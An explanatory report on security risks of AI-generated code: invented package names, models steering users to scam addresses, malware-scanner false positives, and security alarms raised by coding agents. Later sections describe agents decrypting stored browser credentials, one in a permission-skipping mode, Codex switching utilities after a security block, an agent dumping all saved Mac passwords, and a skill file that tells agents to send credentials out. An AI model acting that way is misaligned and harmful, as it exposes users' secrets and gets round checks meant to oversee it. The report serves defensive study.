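Most of those registrations are hard to interpret. One package contained malware, which npm had removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may be malicious, some may be ordinary projects that happen to have the same name, and others may belong to researchers who registered the name to keep attackers from using it.

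Churilov was also able to test whether publishing a list of invented names attracts attackers, because the list of names that all five models had invented was accidentally made public on 30 April 2026 and stayed up for six months. In that time, one of the 104 names that remained after the later corrections was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which matched names of similar frequency and length, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names.

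The test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. The list also seems to have had few readers, with 20 recorded downloads of one archived copy. The test is therefore weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe, and it doesn't show what a determined attacker would do with one.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the test, though the registries had since removed the malware. These names are separate from the 2,282 invented ones because packages had once existed under them. Churilov considers them natural targets for slopsquatting, since models still suggest them.

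The risk probably differs between the two registries. Thirteen of the names are on npm, which has put a placeholder package under each. The security company Socket reviewed some of Churilov's names and judged that an outsider could not exploit one such placeholder. The other ten names are on PyPI, where the packages are simply gone.

A package name's history of malware also doesn't show that attackers chose the name because models invent it. They may have been typosquatting, choosing a name close to that of a popular package, and a model may confuse the same two names. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, under plausible names that a model might invent. That resemblance alone doesn't show that a model had suggested any of the names.

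There is better evidence that people will install a package whose name a model invented. According to Aikido, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Developers who follow instructions like these can install the package without ever asking a model.

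### Why the invention rate is not an infection rate

An invented package name leads to an infection only if an attacker registers it and puts malware under it, the developer or agent installs the package before the registry removes it, and the malicious code runs. A 5% rate of invented names therefore does not mean that one in 20 suggested packages infects a computer.

Churilov's figures give a rough idea of how much the early steps reduce the risk. Across the five models, about 2.7% of generations on average contained an invented package name. If all the names were equally common, about one generation in 3,400 would contain a name that somebody registered within six months. Only one of the 2,282 names is known to have carried malware, and on the same assumption it would appear in about one generation in 86,000. The developer would also have to install the package while it carried the malware.

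This is an illustration, not an estimate, because some invented names are more common than others. The 104 names that all five models invented made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of these names are one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registered a common name could reach far more developers than the average suggests, including users of models from several companies.

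The registries block some of these names. Schipper reports that an earlier list had 127 names that all five models appeared to invent, and that outsiders could register 53 of them after PyPI and Socket ruled out the rest. The real infection rate could be higher or lower than the illustration, and none of these studies measured it. To do that, researchers would need to know which packages developers installed on a model's advice and what those packages contained at the time.

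### The trading script that emptied a wallet

A scam address leads to a harmful website that already exists, so nobody has to register anything after the model makes a mistake. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency this way. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the case from the conversation, which the victim published.

The user asked for a Python script to buy a particular digital token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, the shared ledger that records a cryptocurrency's transactions. After a correction, it wrote a general script for the right blockchain. Neither script contained malicious code. The user then specified that the script had to buy through Pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform.

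Pump.fun had no official service that let a program place trades, so scammers had set up a website that appeared to offer one. They had spread its documentation across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust, and their description closely matched the user's request. ChatGPT's next script sent the purchase to the scammers' address, along with the private key to the user's wallet. A private key is the secret code that gives full control of the money in a wallet, and a legitimate trading service does not need it.

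The script did not work at first, so the user went through several rounds of corrections with ChatGPT, any of which might have been a chance to notice where the key was going. The wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the first successful run.

The user had made an ordinary request, and the program sent a secret to the wrong place without installing malware on the computer. The case shows that a model can give a scam address to somebody who asked about a legitimate service. One case can't show how often this happens, so Chen, Saba and colleagues tried to reproduce it on a large scale.

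### Coding requests made from scam pages

The researchers started with two public databases that together listed about 307,000 known scam addresses. Most of the sites were no longer usable, but the researchers could still collect text from 28,570 pages. They gave the visible text of each page to a language model and asked it to write short coding requests likely to lead another model to that page.

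This produced about 265,000 requests, many of which look like everyday programming work. Chen, Saba and colleagues give examples such as requests for a program that checks a traveller in for a flight through a named website, or one that connects a shop's payment system. None of the requests is an attempt to trick the model into breaking its safety rules.

Four models from 2024 then wrote code for the requests: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and checked it with three services that detect malicious websites. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged. The rate varied from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

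The 4.24% is an average for requests close to known scams. Every request came from a scam page, and the instructions called for wording that would lead a model back to that page. The rate for ordinary programming is presumably much lower, because a request for a date filter, for example, doesn't involve a subject that scammers have chosen.

### How selection raised the rate

For their benchmark, the researchers started with the 3,150 requests, about 1.2% of the total, for which all four models had produced a flagged address. They kept all 1,159 that did not mention a known scam address, plus a random 400 of those that did. Three of the researchers then reviewed these requests and removed 182, including some that asked for a summary or manual instructions instead of code. The team tested seven models from 2025 on the remaining 1,377 requests.

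| Model | Programs with a flagged address, as a share of all requests | Requests blocked by a content filter | Programs with a flagged address, as a share of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
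| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

The newer models' rates of 12.9% to 47.3% do not show that they were several times worse than the older models, at 4.24%, because the selection of requests strongly affects the result. GPT-4o produced a flagged address for about 4.5% of the full set of requests but for 100% of the selected ones, because the researchers had kept only requests on which it failed.

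The researchers did not test the 2025 models on the full set, so the results can't support a comparison between old and new models. Chen, Saba and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against treating its rates as those to expect from natural requests. Many of the requests that the 2024 models failed on also caused failures in the 2025 models, including models from other companies.

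When the researchers gave GPT-4o the selected requests again in November 2025, about two months after the main test, its rate of bad addresses had dropped from 100% to 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Part of the drop could also be due to chance, because the requests were selected for having produced bad addresses. Some of them may produce one only some of the time, so the model would be expected to do better on a second attempt. The settings were meant to make the answers repeatable, but hosted models can still vary.

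Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest rate of flagged addresses largely because its filter blocked 40% of the requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, it produced a flagged address 22.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for GPT-5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

About half of the 1,377 requests concerned cryptocurrency and related technology. The rest covered subjects like online shopping, finance and collecting data from websites, so the problem extends beyond the kind of script that cost the ChatGPT user $2,500.

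### What counted as malicious

In this study, a program counted as "malicious" if any one of the three services flagged any address in it. This rule catches more scams than requiring all three to agree, but it also produces more false positives, because one service's mistake is enough. Chen, Saba and colleagues note that a legitimate website may be on a blocklist because criminals once took it over, even if its owners have since recovered it.

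The three services are also not fully independent checks. In the study's published examples, one service bases its verdict on a blocklist that the researchers had also used to find their scam pages, so its flag can simply repeat the researchers' original label. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of similar test sets, notes that the labels in an earlier version of the study came from automated detectors and that the study reported no measure of agreement between raters.

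Some of the flagged addresses were real scams. The researchers found live scam sites that were missing from their databases and reported them to the maintainers of one blocklist, who confirmed and added 62. Many of the other newly found addresses no longer worked when the researchers checked them later, so a program that used one might simply have failed.

It is also unclear how many of the addresses the models learned from the web. Chen, Saba and colleagues argue that scam content had entered the training data, and point out that the four 2024 models had 2,029 flagged domains in common. But many of the example requests name the scam service, even when they omit its known address. A model could guess the address by adding a common ending such as ".com" to the name, and several models could easily make the same guess. The $2,500 case is better evidence that a model learned the address, because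 the user named only the legitimate platform and the scam site had a different name.

### Why guardrails missed the addresses

Many companies use guardrails, separate software that checks requests to a model and its answers for harmful content. Chen, Saba and colleagues tested whether guardrails would catch the flagged code that the seven 2025 models had written. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails caught only eight of the flagged programs, or under 0.3%, even though the researchers had added the use of scam websites to its list of forbidden content. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of 3,452 programs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught the most, but only 8.43%.

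The poor results are unsurprising because these guardrails assess a text by its content, and a program that pays a scammer can look almost identical to one that pays a legitimate company. The only difference may be the address, which the guardrail can't recognise as a scam unless it has encountered it before or can look it up.

Access to a search engine helped more. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to withhold any code containing an unsafe address, its rate on the selected requests fell from 50% to 29%. In many of the remaining cases, the search results did not clearly identify the site as a scam, or the model used the address without finding any evidence about it.

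## How malware scanners judge a generated program

In the earlier example, antivirus software on a sales employee's laptop blocked the company's packed application, although the file was harmless. Suppose the warning labeled it a Trojan, which is malware that poses as useful software.

A malware scanner on a laptop judges a program by the file itself, where the file came from, and what the scanner's vendor has learned about other files. A harmless program can look suspicious on all three counts. The scanner has no record of whether a person or a model wrote the code.

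### How an engine reaches a verdict

Vendors keep the details of their engines private but publicly describe the main steps. For the sales application, those steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The engine compares the file with signatures of known malware. The simplest signature is a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the whole file that matches only exact copies. Other signatures match a stretch of code that many versions of the same malware have in common. The application is new, so no hash will match it, but a broader signature might.
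2. The engine applies rules, often called heuristics, to traits that malware tends to have. Microsoft lists scrambled code, unusual install locations and misleading names among the traits that make a false positive more likely.
3. A machine-learning model turns many features of the file, such as its structure and the system functions it uses, into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the engine reports a detection, even though no single line of the program caused it.
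4. The engine, or another part of the operating system, checks the file's reputation. This depends mainly on how many people have used the file without trouble and on who signed it.

Engines can also watch a program while it runs, which matters more for alarms about an agent's own actions.

Rules and machine-learning models let an engine catch malware that nobody has catalogued, but they also cause more mistakes. VirusTotal (2015) warned that generic signatures and heuristics very often led to mistaken detections. Microsoft says its more aggressive models sometimes misclassify normal files, and Sophos' *Deal with malware detected by deep learning* gives customers a similar warning.

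Reputation checks work against almost any new program. Microsoft says SmartScreen, the part of Windows that checks downloads, considers whether a trusted publisher signed the file and whether other people have downloaded that exact file without signs of harm. A digital signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. A new file can need several weeks and hundreds of clean installs from a wide audience before SmartScreen stops warning about it, so a program used only by a company's 40 sales staff may never get enough installs.

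Each new version of an unsigned program also starts with no reputation. If the agent fixes a bug in the date filter and rebuilds the application, the new file has no history, even if staff used the old one for months. With signing, later versions can benefit from the publisher's good record, but even a signed program can trigger warnings at first.

A SmartScreen warning of this kind means the file is unfamiliar, not that an engine found malware in it. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a personal blog post by a member of Microsoft's Defender team, therefore advises users to find out which product blocked a file before reporting a false positive.

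Vendors have a reason to distrust unfamiliar files. *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Stewart, 2017), a slide deck from Microsoft's Defender team, reported that 96% of malware turned up only once. But a small company's own application may be just as rare, so this doesn't mean that most files that turn up only once are malware.

### Why packaging tools cause false positives

Python code normally runs only on a computer that has Python installed. PyInstaller, a popular free tool, removes this requirement by putting the code, its packages and the software that runs Python into one file. It adds a small loader that unpacks and starts everything, and this loader is much the same in every program PyInstaller builds.

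In *Trojan detected in 5.13?*, Niedenzu (2023) asked about a detection in one of PyInstaller's own installation files. Jasper Harrison, a core PyInstaller developer, replied that many amateur malware authors package their work with the tool, and that all PyInstaller programs share a binary signature, which results in many false positives.

*PyFEX* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python programs, reports that when a standard static analyser scans a packaged file, it examines the packaging tool's legitimate loader instead of the program's own code. The analyser can then flag a harmless program if it associates the loader with malware, or miss a harmful one if it treats the loader as normal.

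Developers' own accounts of such detections are useful examples, but the developers want their programs cleared, and outsiders have rarely checked their claims. In *False positive for my Python app*, a developer asked the security company Palo Alto Networks to withdraw a "Generic.ml" detection on a program built with PyInstaller. The company reviewed the file and kept its malware verdict. The developer objected that the program never connected to the internet or changed system settings, and that Microsoft and other vendors had cleared it, but the exchange doesn't show who was right.

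In *Pyinstaller*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one developer reported better results, saying that Microsoft fixed the problem after receiving a copy of the program. The thread also mentions developers who wanted to know how to stop the detection from returning with later releases.

Programs written in Go often cause false positives as well. The Go project's FAQ, quoted by ajstarks in *Helping to fixing Windows virus scanner false positives* (2019), describes these detections as common on Windows and almost always mistaken. It says scanners misread the structure of Go programs, which they encounter less often than programs in other languages. On ajstarks' own computer, though, the warnings were about reputation, not structure. Paolo C. reported detections in an official Go download in *Golang and virustotal* (2022), and someone replied on the mailing list that this happens with every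 new release.

Khan gives the most detailed account in *My Open Source Security Scanner Got Flagged as a Trojan*. Khan had written a free security tool in Go and tried its installer on a clean Windows laptop. The installer reported success, but Microsoft Defender had already deleted the program, labeling it "Trojan:Win32/Bearfoos.B!ml". Of the 71 engines on VirusTotal, only Microsoft's flagged the file.

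According to Khan, Defender does not react when users compile the tool from source code on their own machines. Khan attributes this to a marker that Windows attaches to downloaded files, and considers the downloaded and compiled programs otherwise identical. The explanation is plausible, but two builds of the same source code can differ, and Khan does not describe comparing the files. The public source code, which anyone can inspect, is better evidence of whether the tool is harmless than the lack of alarms from 70 engines.

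A controlled test suggests that malware scanners don't flag harmless programs merely because they are new. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) built 156 harmless programs, mostly from well-known open-source projects. VirusTotal had never scanned these files, yet its engines produced almost no false positives on them.

The researchers then made 80 obfuscated versions of two other harmless programs, a sorting program and a text editor. Obfuscation scrambles a program to make it hard to analyse, and companies use it legitimately to protect their software from copying. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them.

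The study did not test Go or PyInstaller, which is not an obfuscation tool. Its results still fit the developers' accounts, because in each case the engines seem to react to how a program is built rather than what it does. The test covered malware detections, so it doesn't contradict what Microsoft says about reputation warnings on new files.

### How often a detection is right

The chance that a detection is correct depends on the quality of the engine and on how common malware is among the files it scans. In an invented example, 20 out of 10,000 new programs are malicious, and an engine catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

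| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,880 | about 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 118 detections, or about 15%, are malicious programs, although the engine classifies about 99% of all the programs correctly. Harmless programs are so common that the small share the engine flags by mistake outnumbers the malicious programs it flags, even though it catches almost all of those.

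If 2,000 of the 10,000 programs were malicious, as might happen on a website that offers pirated software, the same engine would flag 1,800 malicious programs and 80 harmless ones. About 96% of its detections would then be correct. A detection is therefore weaker evidence of malware in a program that a developer has just built from familiar source code than in one from a stranger.

The false positive rate also varies with the type of program. If it were 5% for new programs built with a common packaging tool, the engine would wrongly flag 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, and only about 3.5% of the programs it flagged would be malicious.

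### Reading a count such as 1 of 71

VirusTotal produces no verdict of its own, according to its page *I am experiencing a false positive*. A result of 1 of 71 means that 71 engines reviewed the file and one flagged it. "Undetected" means only that an engine does not detect the file as malicious, according to VirusTotal's *Reports*. An engine gives no verdict if it runs out of time or cannot process that type of file.

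A flag on VirusTotal does not always mean that the vendor's customers would see a warning. According to VirusTotal, vendors very often set up their engines differently there, with stronger heuristics or test versions of new signatures. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* adds that some engines may be more aggressive because they are designed to guard company networks, where false positives are less visible.

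Zhu and colleagues compared 36 engines on VirusTotal with the same vendors' desktop products. For 26 vendors, the desktop product's detections were more often correct, but for 25, the VirusTotal engine caught more malware. All the malware in this test came from four ransomware programs, so the result may not apply to other kinds.

With so many engines, a single false positive is not surprising. Take another invented example, in which 70 engines each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files, independently of one another. The chance that a harmless file gets at least one flag is:

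`1 − 0.999^70 ≈ 0.068`

This is about 6.8%, or one harmless file in 15, even though each engine wrongly flags only one in a thousand. Well-known programs get false flags too. In 2022 scans listed in *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023), 1 of 68 engines flagged the installer for the file compression program 7-Zip, and 1 of 69 flagged the Firefox installer. No engine flagged the installers for Chrome or Dropbox.

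Developers should consider confidentiality before they upload a private program to get such a count. VirusTotal's *How it works* says the service may share the contents of submitted files with paying customers. If the agent has left a database password in the sales application, the upload could expose it.

### Engines that agree with one another

Antivirus engines are not independent of one another. *ClarAVy* (2025), a paper about a tool that combines antivirus results, gives three main reasons: some vendors license another company's engine, some products belong to the same company, and some copy other products' detections. VirusTotal also shares scan results with participating vendors, who use them to improve their systems.

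Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year, then compared the engines' sequences of verdicts. Six engines, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, gave nearly identical sequences for about 98% of the files. Microsoft's engine, Cyren's and two from McAfee formed another group with closely matching verdicts.

Some engines also tended to change a verdict shortly after others did. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites what appears to be this study as evidence that copying between engines is widespread. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, because engines could also be reacting at different speeds to the same outside source, such as a blocklist.

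Shared data changes the calculation for 70 engines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they form seven groups of ten, and that the engines in each group always give the same verdict. There are then only seven independent chances of a mistake, but each mistake produces ten flags.

| Harmless file gets | 70 independent engines | Seven groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 6.8% | 0.7% |
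| At least ten flags | Practically never | 0.7% |

If the engines were independent, a count of 10 out of 70 would be extremely strong evidence of malware. If they instead came in groups of ten that always gave the same verdict, about one harmless file in 140 would have that count, and the ten flags would be no stronger evidence than one engine's verdict. Real engines fall somewhere between these extremes. *ClarAVy* accounts for related products by counting them as one vote when they give the same label.

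Engines can also make the same mistake without sharing any data. If several vendors train their models on malware built with PyInstaller, each model may separately learn to treat the loader as a sign of malware.

This makes it hard to say how many flags are enough. Zhu and colleagues found 93 research papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's results, and 50 of these treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. In their own test, a threshold of 2 to 15 engines worked well when the harmless files were not obfuscated. When those files were obfuscated, only a threshold of about 45 to 55 engines could catch half the malware while keeping at least 95% of detections correct. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a large collection of Android apps, found that a higher threshold makes the labels more trustworthy but misses considerably more malware.

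### Verdicts that change

An engine's verdict on the same file can change from one day to the next. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 2.57 million changes, and more than half came from reversals in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. About two-thirds of all changes occurred when the vendor had updated the engine. Another 15% occurred even though the engine's version and update date were the same on both days, and the researchers could not explain these.

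These changes matter most when a single flag is enough to call a file malicious. Under that rule, 41.6% of the files switched between malicious and harmless labels during the study, compared with 3.1% when two flags were required.

About half the files had no flags on the first day, and 81% of those received at least one later. But the study's totals imply that no more than about 6% of them ever had two flags at the same time, so most of the later detections were isolated. The researchers did not know which of these files were malicious, so some of the isolated flags may have been correct. The data are from 2018 and 2019, and the vendors have since changed their engines.

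Detections of real malware can rise quickly as vendors learn about it. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (Abrams, 2017) describes a malicious file that 3 of 39 engines on another multi-engine service detected on 5 June 2017. Four days later, 34 of 61 engines on VirusTotal detected it. A rescan after several days can therefore be more informative than the first result. If the sales application goes from one flag to none, the flag was probably a mistake. If unrelated engines start to flag it, the developer should take the first detection more seriously.

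### What makes a detection more or less worrying

A detection's name gives some idea of what triggered it. Names like the one Khan received include the type of malware, the platform, the family and the variant. Microsoft says only that the suffix after the exclamation mark is for internal use. A reply to *Question behavior same malware* on the company's community forum says that "!ml" typically indicates a machine-learning detection rather than a specific, fully analysed family.

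A generic name from one engine is weaker evidence than a specific family name from several unrelated engines, because a family name suggests the file resembles malware that analysts have studied. But family names can mislead. Abrams scanned a joke program that only displayed a message and shouted an embarrassing sentence. Twelve of the results included the word "joke", while nine named a family that Abrams associates mostly with password stealers and programs that download malware. Twenty other engines reported nothing.

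The developer can also read the source code, rebuild the application on a clean machine and scan the new file to see whether the detection recurs. It also helps to pack a trivial program, such as one that only prints a greeting, with the same tool and scan that. If the trivial program gets the same detection, the loader is probably the cause. If only the original file is detected, it may contain something that is not in the source code. A clean result for the rebuilt application does not clear the original file, since even a small change can stop a narrow signature from matching.

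The developer also has to review the application's packages and web addresses, since a rebuild with the same bad package would reproduce the problem. VirusTotal runs submitted files in an isolated environment and records what they do, so the developer can check which addresses the application tried to contact. The sales application needs to reach the company's database, but a connection to a server that nobody recognises is more worrying than one engine's generic detection.

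Only the engine's vendor can correct a detection that the developer still believes is wrong. VirusTotal advises developers to rescan the file first, in case the vendor has already corrected the detection, and then to contact the vendor. According to Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ*, developers can't prevent the problem by asking the company to put their programs on a list of safe files, but consistent signing helps its researchers identify where a program came from. VirusTotal (2018) points out that false positives are especially hard on small companies, which may wait longer for a vendor's attention and seldom have staff to deal with the problem.

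People who receive the program usually can't inspect its source code or build, so they have less evidence than the developer for judging a detection. The text/plain post urges extreme care before anyone concludes that a detection is false, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. The developer's assurance that the warning is harmless is weak evidence, since an attacker would say the same thing.

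### What a clean scan leaves open

A clean scan makes malware less likely but doesn't show that a program is safe. In the first invented example, one in 500 of all the programs was malicious, but only about one in 5,000 of those the engine did not flag. The benefit depends on how much malware the engine catches. If it caught only half, about one in 1,000 of the unflagged programs would be malicious.

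A detection rate that low is possible for unfamiliar malware. In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) found that existing engines missed 45.71% of 977 malicious programs that language models had helped to create. Engines also sometimes miss malware written by people. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware based on experts' reports, includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine detected. By contrast, more than 42 engines detected even the hardest samples of another family, Cookiethief.

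A vendor's product may still catch a file that its engine does not flag on VirusTotal. Abrams notes that vendors sometimes withhold a detection from public scanning services because malware authors use those services to check whether anyone has noticed their work. Other parts of a security product may also stop an infection without identifying the file.

A scan of the packed application also misses project files that influence the agent but never become part of the program. These include standing instructions, settings and "skills" (reusable instructions for a particular kind of task). Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) argue in *Beyond source code* that companies need to scan these files too. An agent may follow the instructions in them before the developer has read them. Quintero works at VirusTotal and Kapellmann Zafra at Google, which owns VirusTotal.

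The article describes one skill file that directed agents to send login credentials to an outside server and still had no detections after nearly two months. Such a file contains ordinary sentences instead of harmful code, so a conventional engine has little to match. The companies propose a VirusTotal feature that uses AI to analyse what the instructions would make an agent do. They have an interest in promoting this feature, and the article supports it with selected examples, not error rates. In one example, the feature flagged a coding assistant for sending clipboard contents to a server, but the article describes the assistant as probably harmless.

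*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner called SkillSpector on about 67,000 skills, and found that the results depended heavily on the type of scanner. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the total, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, compared with 6.8% for SkillSpector. The study attributes this to the scanners' different purposes, since antivirus engines look for malware in the code that comes with a skill.

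### Comparing AI-written and human-written programs

None of these studies compares scan results for harmless AI-written programs with results for similar human-written ones, so they don't show whether engines flag the AI-written programs more often. Zhu and colleagues measured false positives on human-written software, while Saha and Shukla tested malware.

Even if engines did flag AI-written programs more often overall, the reason might be how people build and distribute them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engines flag 10% of new, unsigned programs built with a common packaging tool and 1% of established, signed programs, whoever wrote them. If 80% of AI-written programs and 20% of human-written ones belong to the first group, engines will flag 8.2% of the AI-written programs and 2.8% of the human-written ones. That is nearly a threefold difference, even though authorship has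 no effect on whether a program is flagged.

In a fair comparison, people and models would write programs from the same specifications, and reviewers would confirm that the finished programs were harmless. Researchers would then build the programs with the same tool, sign all of them or none, and scan them on the same days. If engines still flagged the AI-written programs more often, something about the code itself would be causing more false positives. This would not show that AI-written software is more likely to be malicious, because every program in the test would be harmless. To find that out, researchers would have to take a representative sample of programs in real use and establish what each one does, instead of relying on flags.

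## Security alarms set off by the agent's own actions

An agent can set off a security alarm before there is a finished program to scan. Suppose it has built the date filter and needs to check it in a browser. The sales page requires a login, so the agent tries to reuse the developer's, which the browser stores in encrypted form. It asks Windows to decrypt the saved login data. Password-stealing malware does the same, so the laptop's security software blocks the attempt as credential theft.

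### Why an agent can look like an intruder

Behavioural detection uses rules about what programs do, such as which other programs they start, which stored secrets they open and where they connect. Blocking rules stop the action, while silent rules only record it so that analysts can link it to other events later.

An agent's commands run under the developer's account, as an intruder's would after taking it over. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Uber's system for monitoring agents, points out that ordinary security software records file writes and network calls but not the prompt or reasoning behind them. The records therefore don't include the developer's request, which would explain the browser login.

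Canale and Soulis (2026) argue more generally in *Detecting Shadow AI* that if two programs behave identically, a detector that considers only behaviour must give both the same verdict. They tested two simple rules for spotting agents, both of which look for a program that has an encrypted internet connection and runs commands. Each rule flagged four of nine harmless workloads. Three were scripts that the researchers had written to imitate agents, and the fourth was a routine package installation. Because of the imitation scripts, the result doesn't give a false positive rate for ordinary work. The test was about finding agents rather than attacks, but the same logic applies when an agent and an intruder run the same commands.

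### A week of alarms on Windows

In July 2026, the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, which covers seven days of June data from Windows machines where coding agents had set off Sophos' behavioural rules. Sophos counted machines rather than alarms, so an agent that repeated a blocked command 50 times did not inflate the figures.

Among the blocking rules, credential access (attempts to reach stored passwords and logins) made up 56.2% and execution (running code in ways attackers often do) made up 28.8%. Among the silent rules, evasion (techniques for avoiding detection) made up 38.5%, command and control (traffic resembling an attacker's link to a hijacked machine) 34.0%, and execution 11.1%. Sophos attributes the pattern among the silent rules to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in styles that attackers also use.

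These percentages are shares of the machines on which an agent set off a rule. Sophos does not report how many machines were running agents in total, so the figures do not give an alarm rate. They could be the same whether agents caused alarms on most of the machines running them or on one in 10,000.

The number of machines may also have been small. Sophos published only percentages. Adaptive protection, a further group of blocking rules, made up 4.1%, and the smallest total that fits all three blocking shares is 73, with counts of 41, 21 and 3. The total could be larger, but if it was 73, a single machine would change a share by more than a percentage point. Sophos describes the data as a "first-pass, short signal dump".

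### What the agents were doing

The rule behind the largest share of credential blocks (42.6%) detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved credentials. Sophos traced one example to Claude Code using a browser-control skill from GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but thinks the rule fired correctly, because it is meant to block this action.

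In another case, Claude Code closed the browser and ran a script that read the credentials stored in it. The record also shows a command that listed the logins saved in Windows. The agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission. Sophos does not say whether this case was harmless. It says only that the listing alone would have been enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

In the repeated-download example, OpenAI's Codex was trying to fetch a Python installer from the language's official website. It used a built-in Windows utility that attackers often misuse to download malware, and Sophos blocked it. Over the next ten minutes, the agent tried several variations and then switched to a second built-in utility, which another rule blocked. According to Sophos, changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Agents now do it routinely,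 because they also try alternatives to get past ordinary errors.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set off a different rule by writing a script into the Windows startup folder. Programs in that folder run whenever the user logs in, so malware uses it to survive a restart. The filename suggested that the script launched an application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose.

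The adaptive protection rules blocked programs with a poor reputation score. In every such case Sophos examined, an agent had tried to run a little-known program, and none of the programs appeared malicious. This is unsurprising, since an agent may well run a tool it built minutes earlier, which has no reputation yet. There were 73 blocks in total, but they occurred on only three machines.

### How often such alarms are attacks

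A separate Sophos review, Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, covers a year of investigations for customers, from July 2025 to June 2026. Sophos had tagged 86 cases as involving AI:

- 34 were confirmed attacks.
- 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered behavioural detections.
- 27 mentioned AI only in passing.

Sophos's cases do not establish that an alarm from a coding agent is more likely than not to be an attack. Most of the attacks did not involve a real agent. Sophos added four cases during its investigations, bringing the total to 38, and in 30 of those, criminals had disguised malware as AI software, most often as Claude. The cases also include only those that reached Sophos's investigators, so they leave out alarms that nobody thought worth pursuing.

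In two of the attacks, a malicious package ran on a customer's machine, but Sophos could not determine whether a person or an agent had installed it. The review found no confirmed case of an agent carrying out an attack with minimal human involvement.

Intezer, which sells automated alert triage, has a larger dataset. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

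| Classification | Share of AI-related alerts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate activity | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Unsafe use, with no attacker involved | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

None of the real attacks came from an organisation's own agent. Those Fishbein describes were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies. The unsafe uses included an agent that wrote every password stored on a Mac to a temporary file to read one of them. Severity labels were a poor guide to danger. At one customer, a single rule that fired while an agent was setting up its working environment produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts in the entire dataset.

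These are shares of alerts, so they don't give a rate per machine or per session either. They also depend on Intezer's own classification, and the company benefits if customers believe they have too many false alarms to handle by hand. Even so, both companies found many harmless alarms from agents and no confirmed case of a customer being attacked by its own agent.

### Telling an agent from an attacker

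An analyst who receives one of these alarms has to work out what the agent was trying to do. Elastic, another security company, published a detailed example from 23 July 2026. On a developer's Mac, commands started by Claude Code logged in to a web address and downloaded spending figures. The session also made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed background jobs to keep the connection running after a restart.

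Elastic's analysts first put the alerts in order. Tunnel software, which can open a private computer to outside connections, had been setting off alarms on the machine for three days. On 23 July the login, the tunnel and the background jobs all appeared in the same session, and together they looked more like one project than unrelated events.

The analysts then found that the web address belonged to a free tunnel provider. Developers use such providers to share work running on their own computers, and attackers use them to reach machines they have broken into, so a warning about the provider doesn't establish who is using it. A script also kept contacting the login page until it got an answer, which resembles malware reporting to its operator, but a developer's script might do the same while waiting for an application to start. Some status messages were in Russian, which may mean only that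 the developer speaks Russian.

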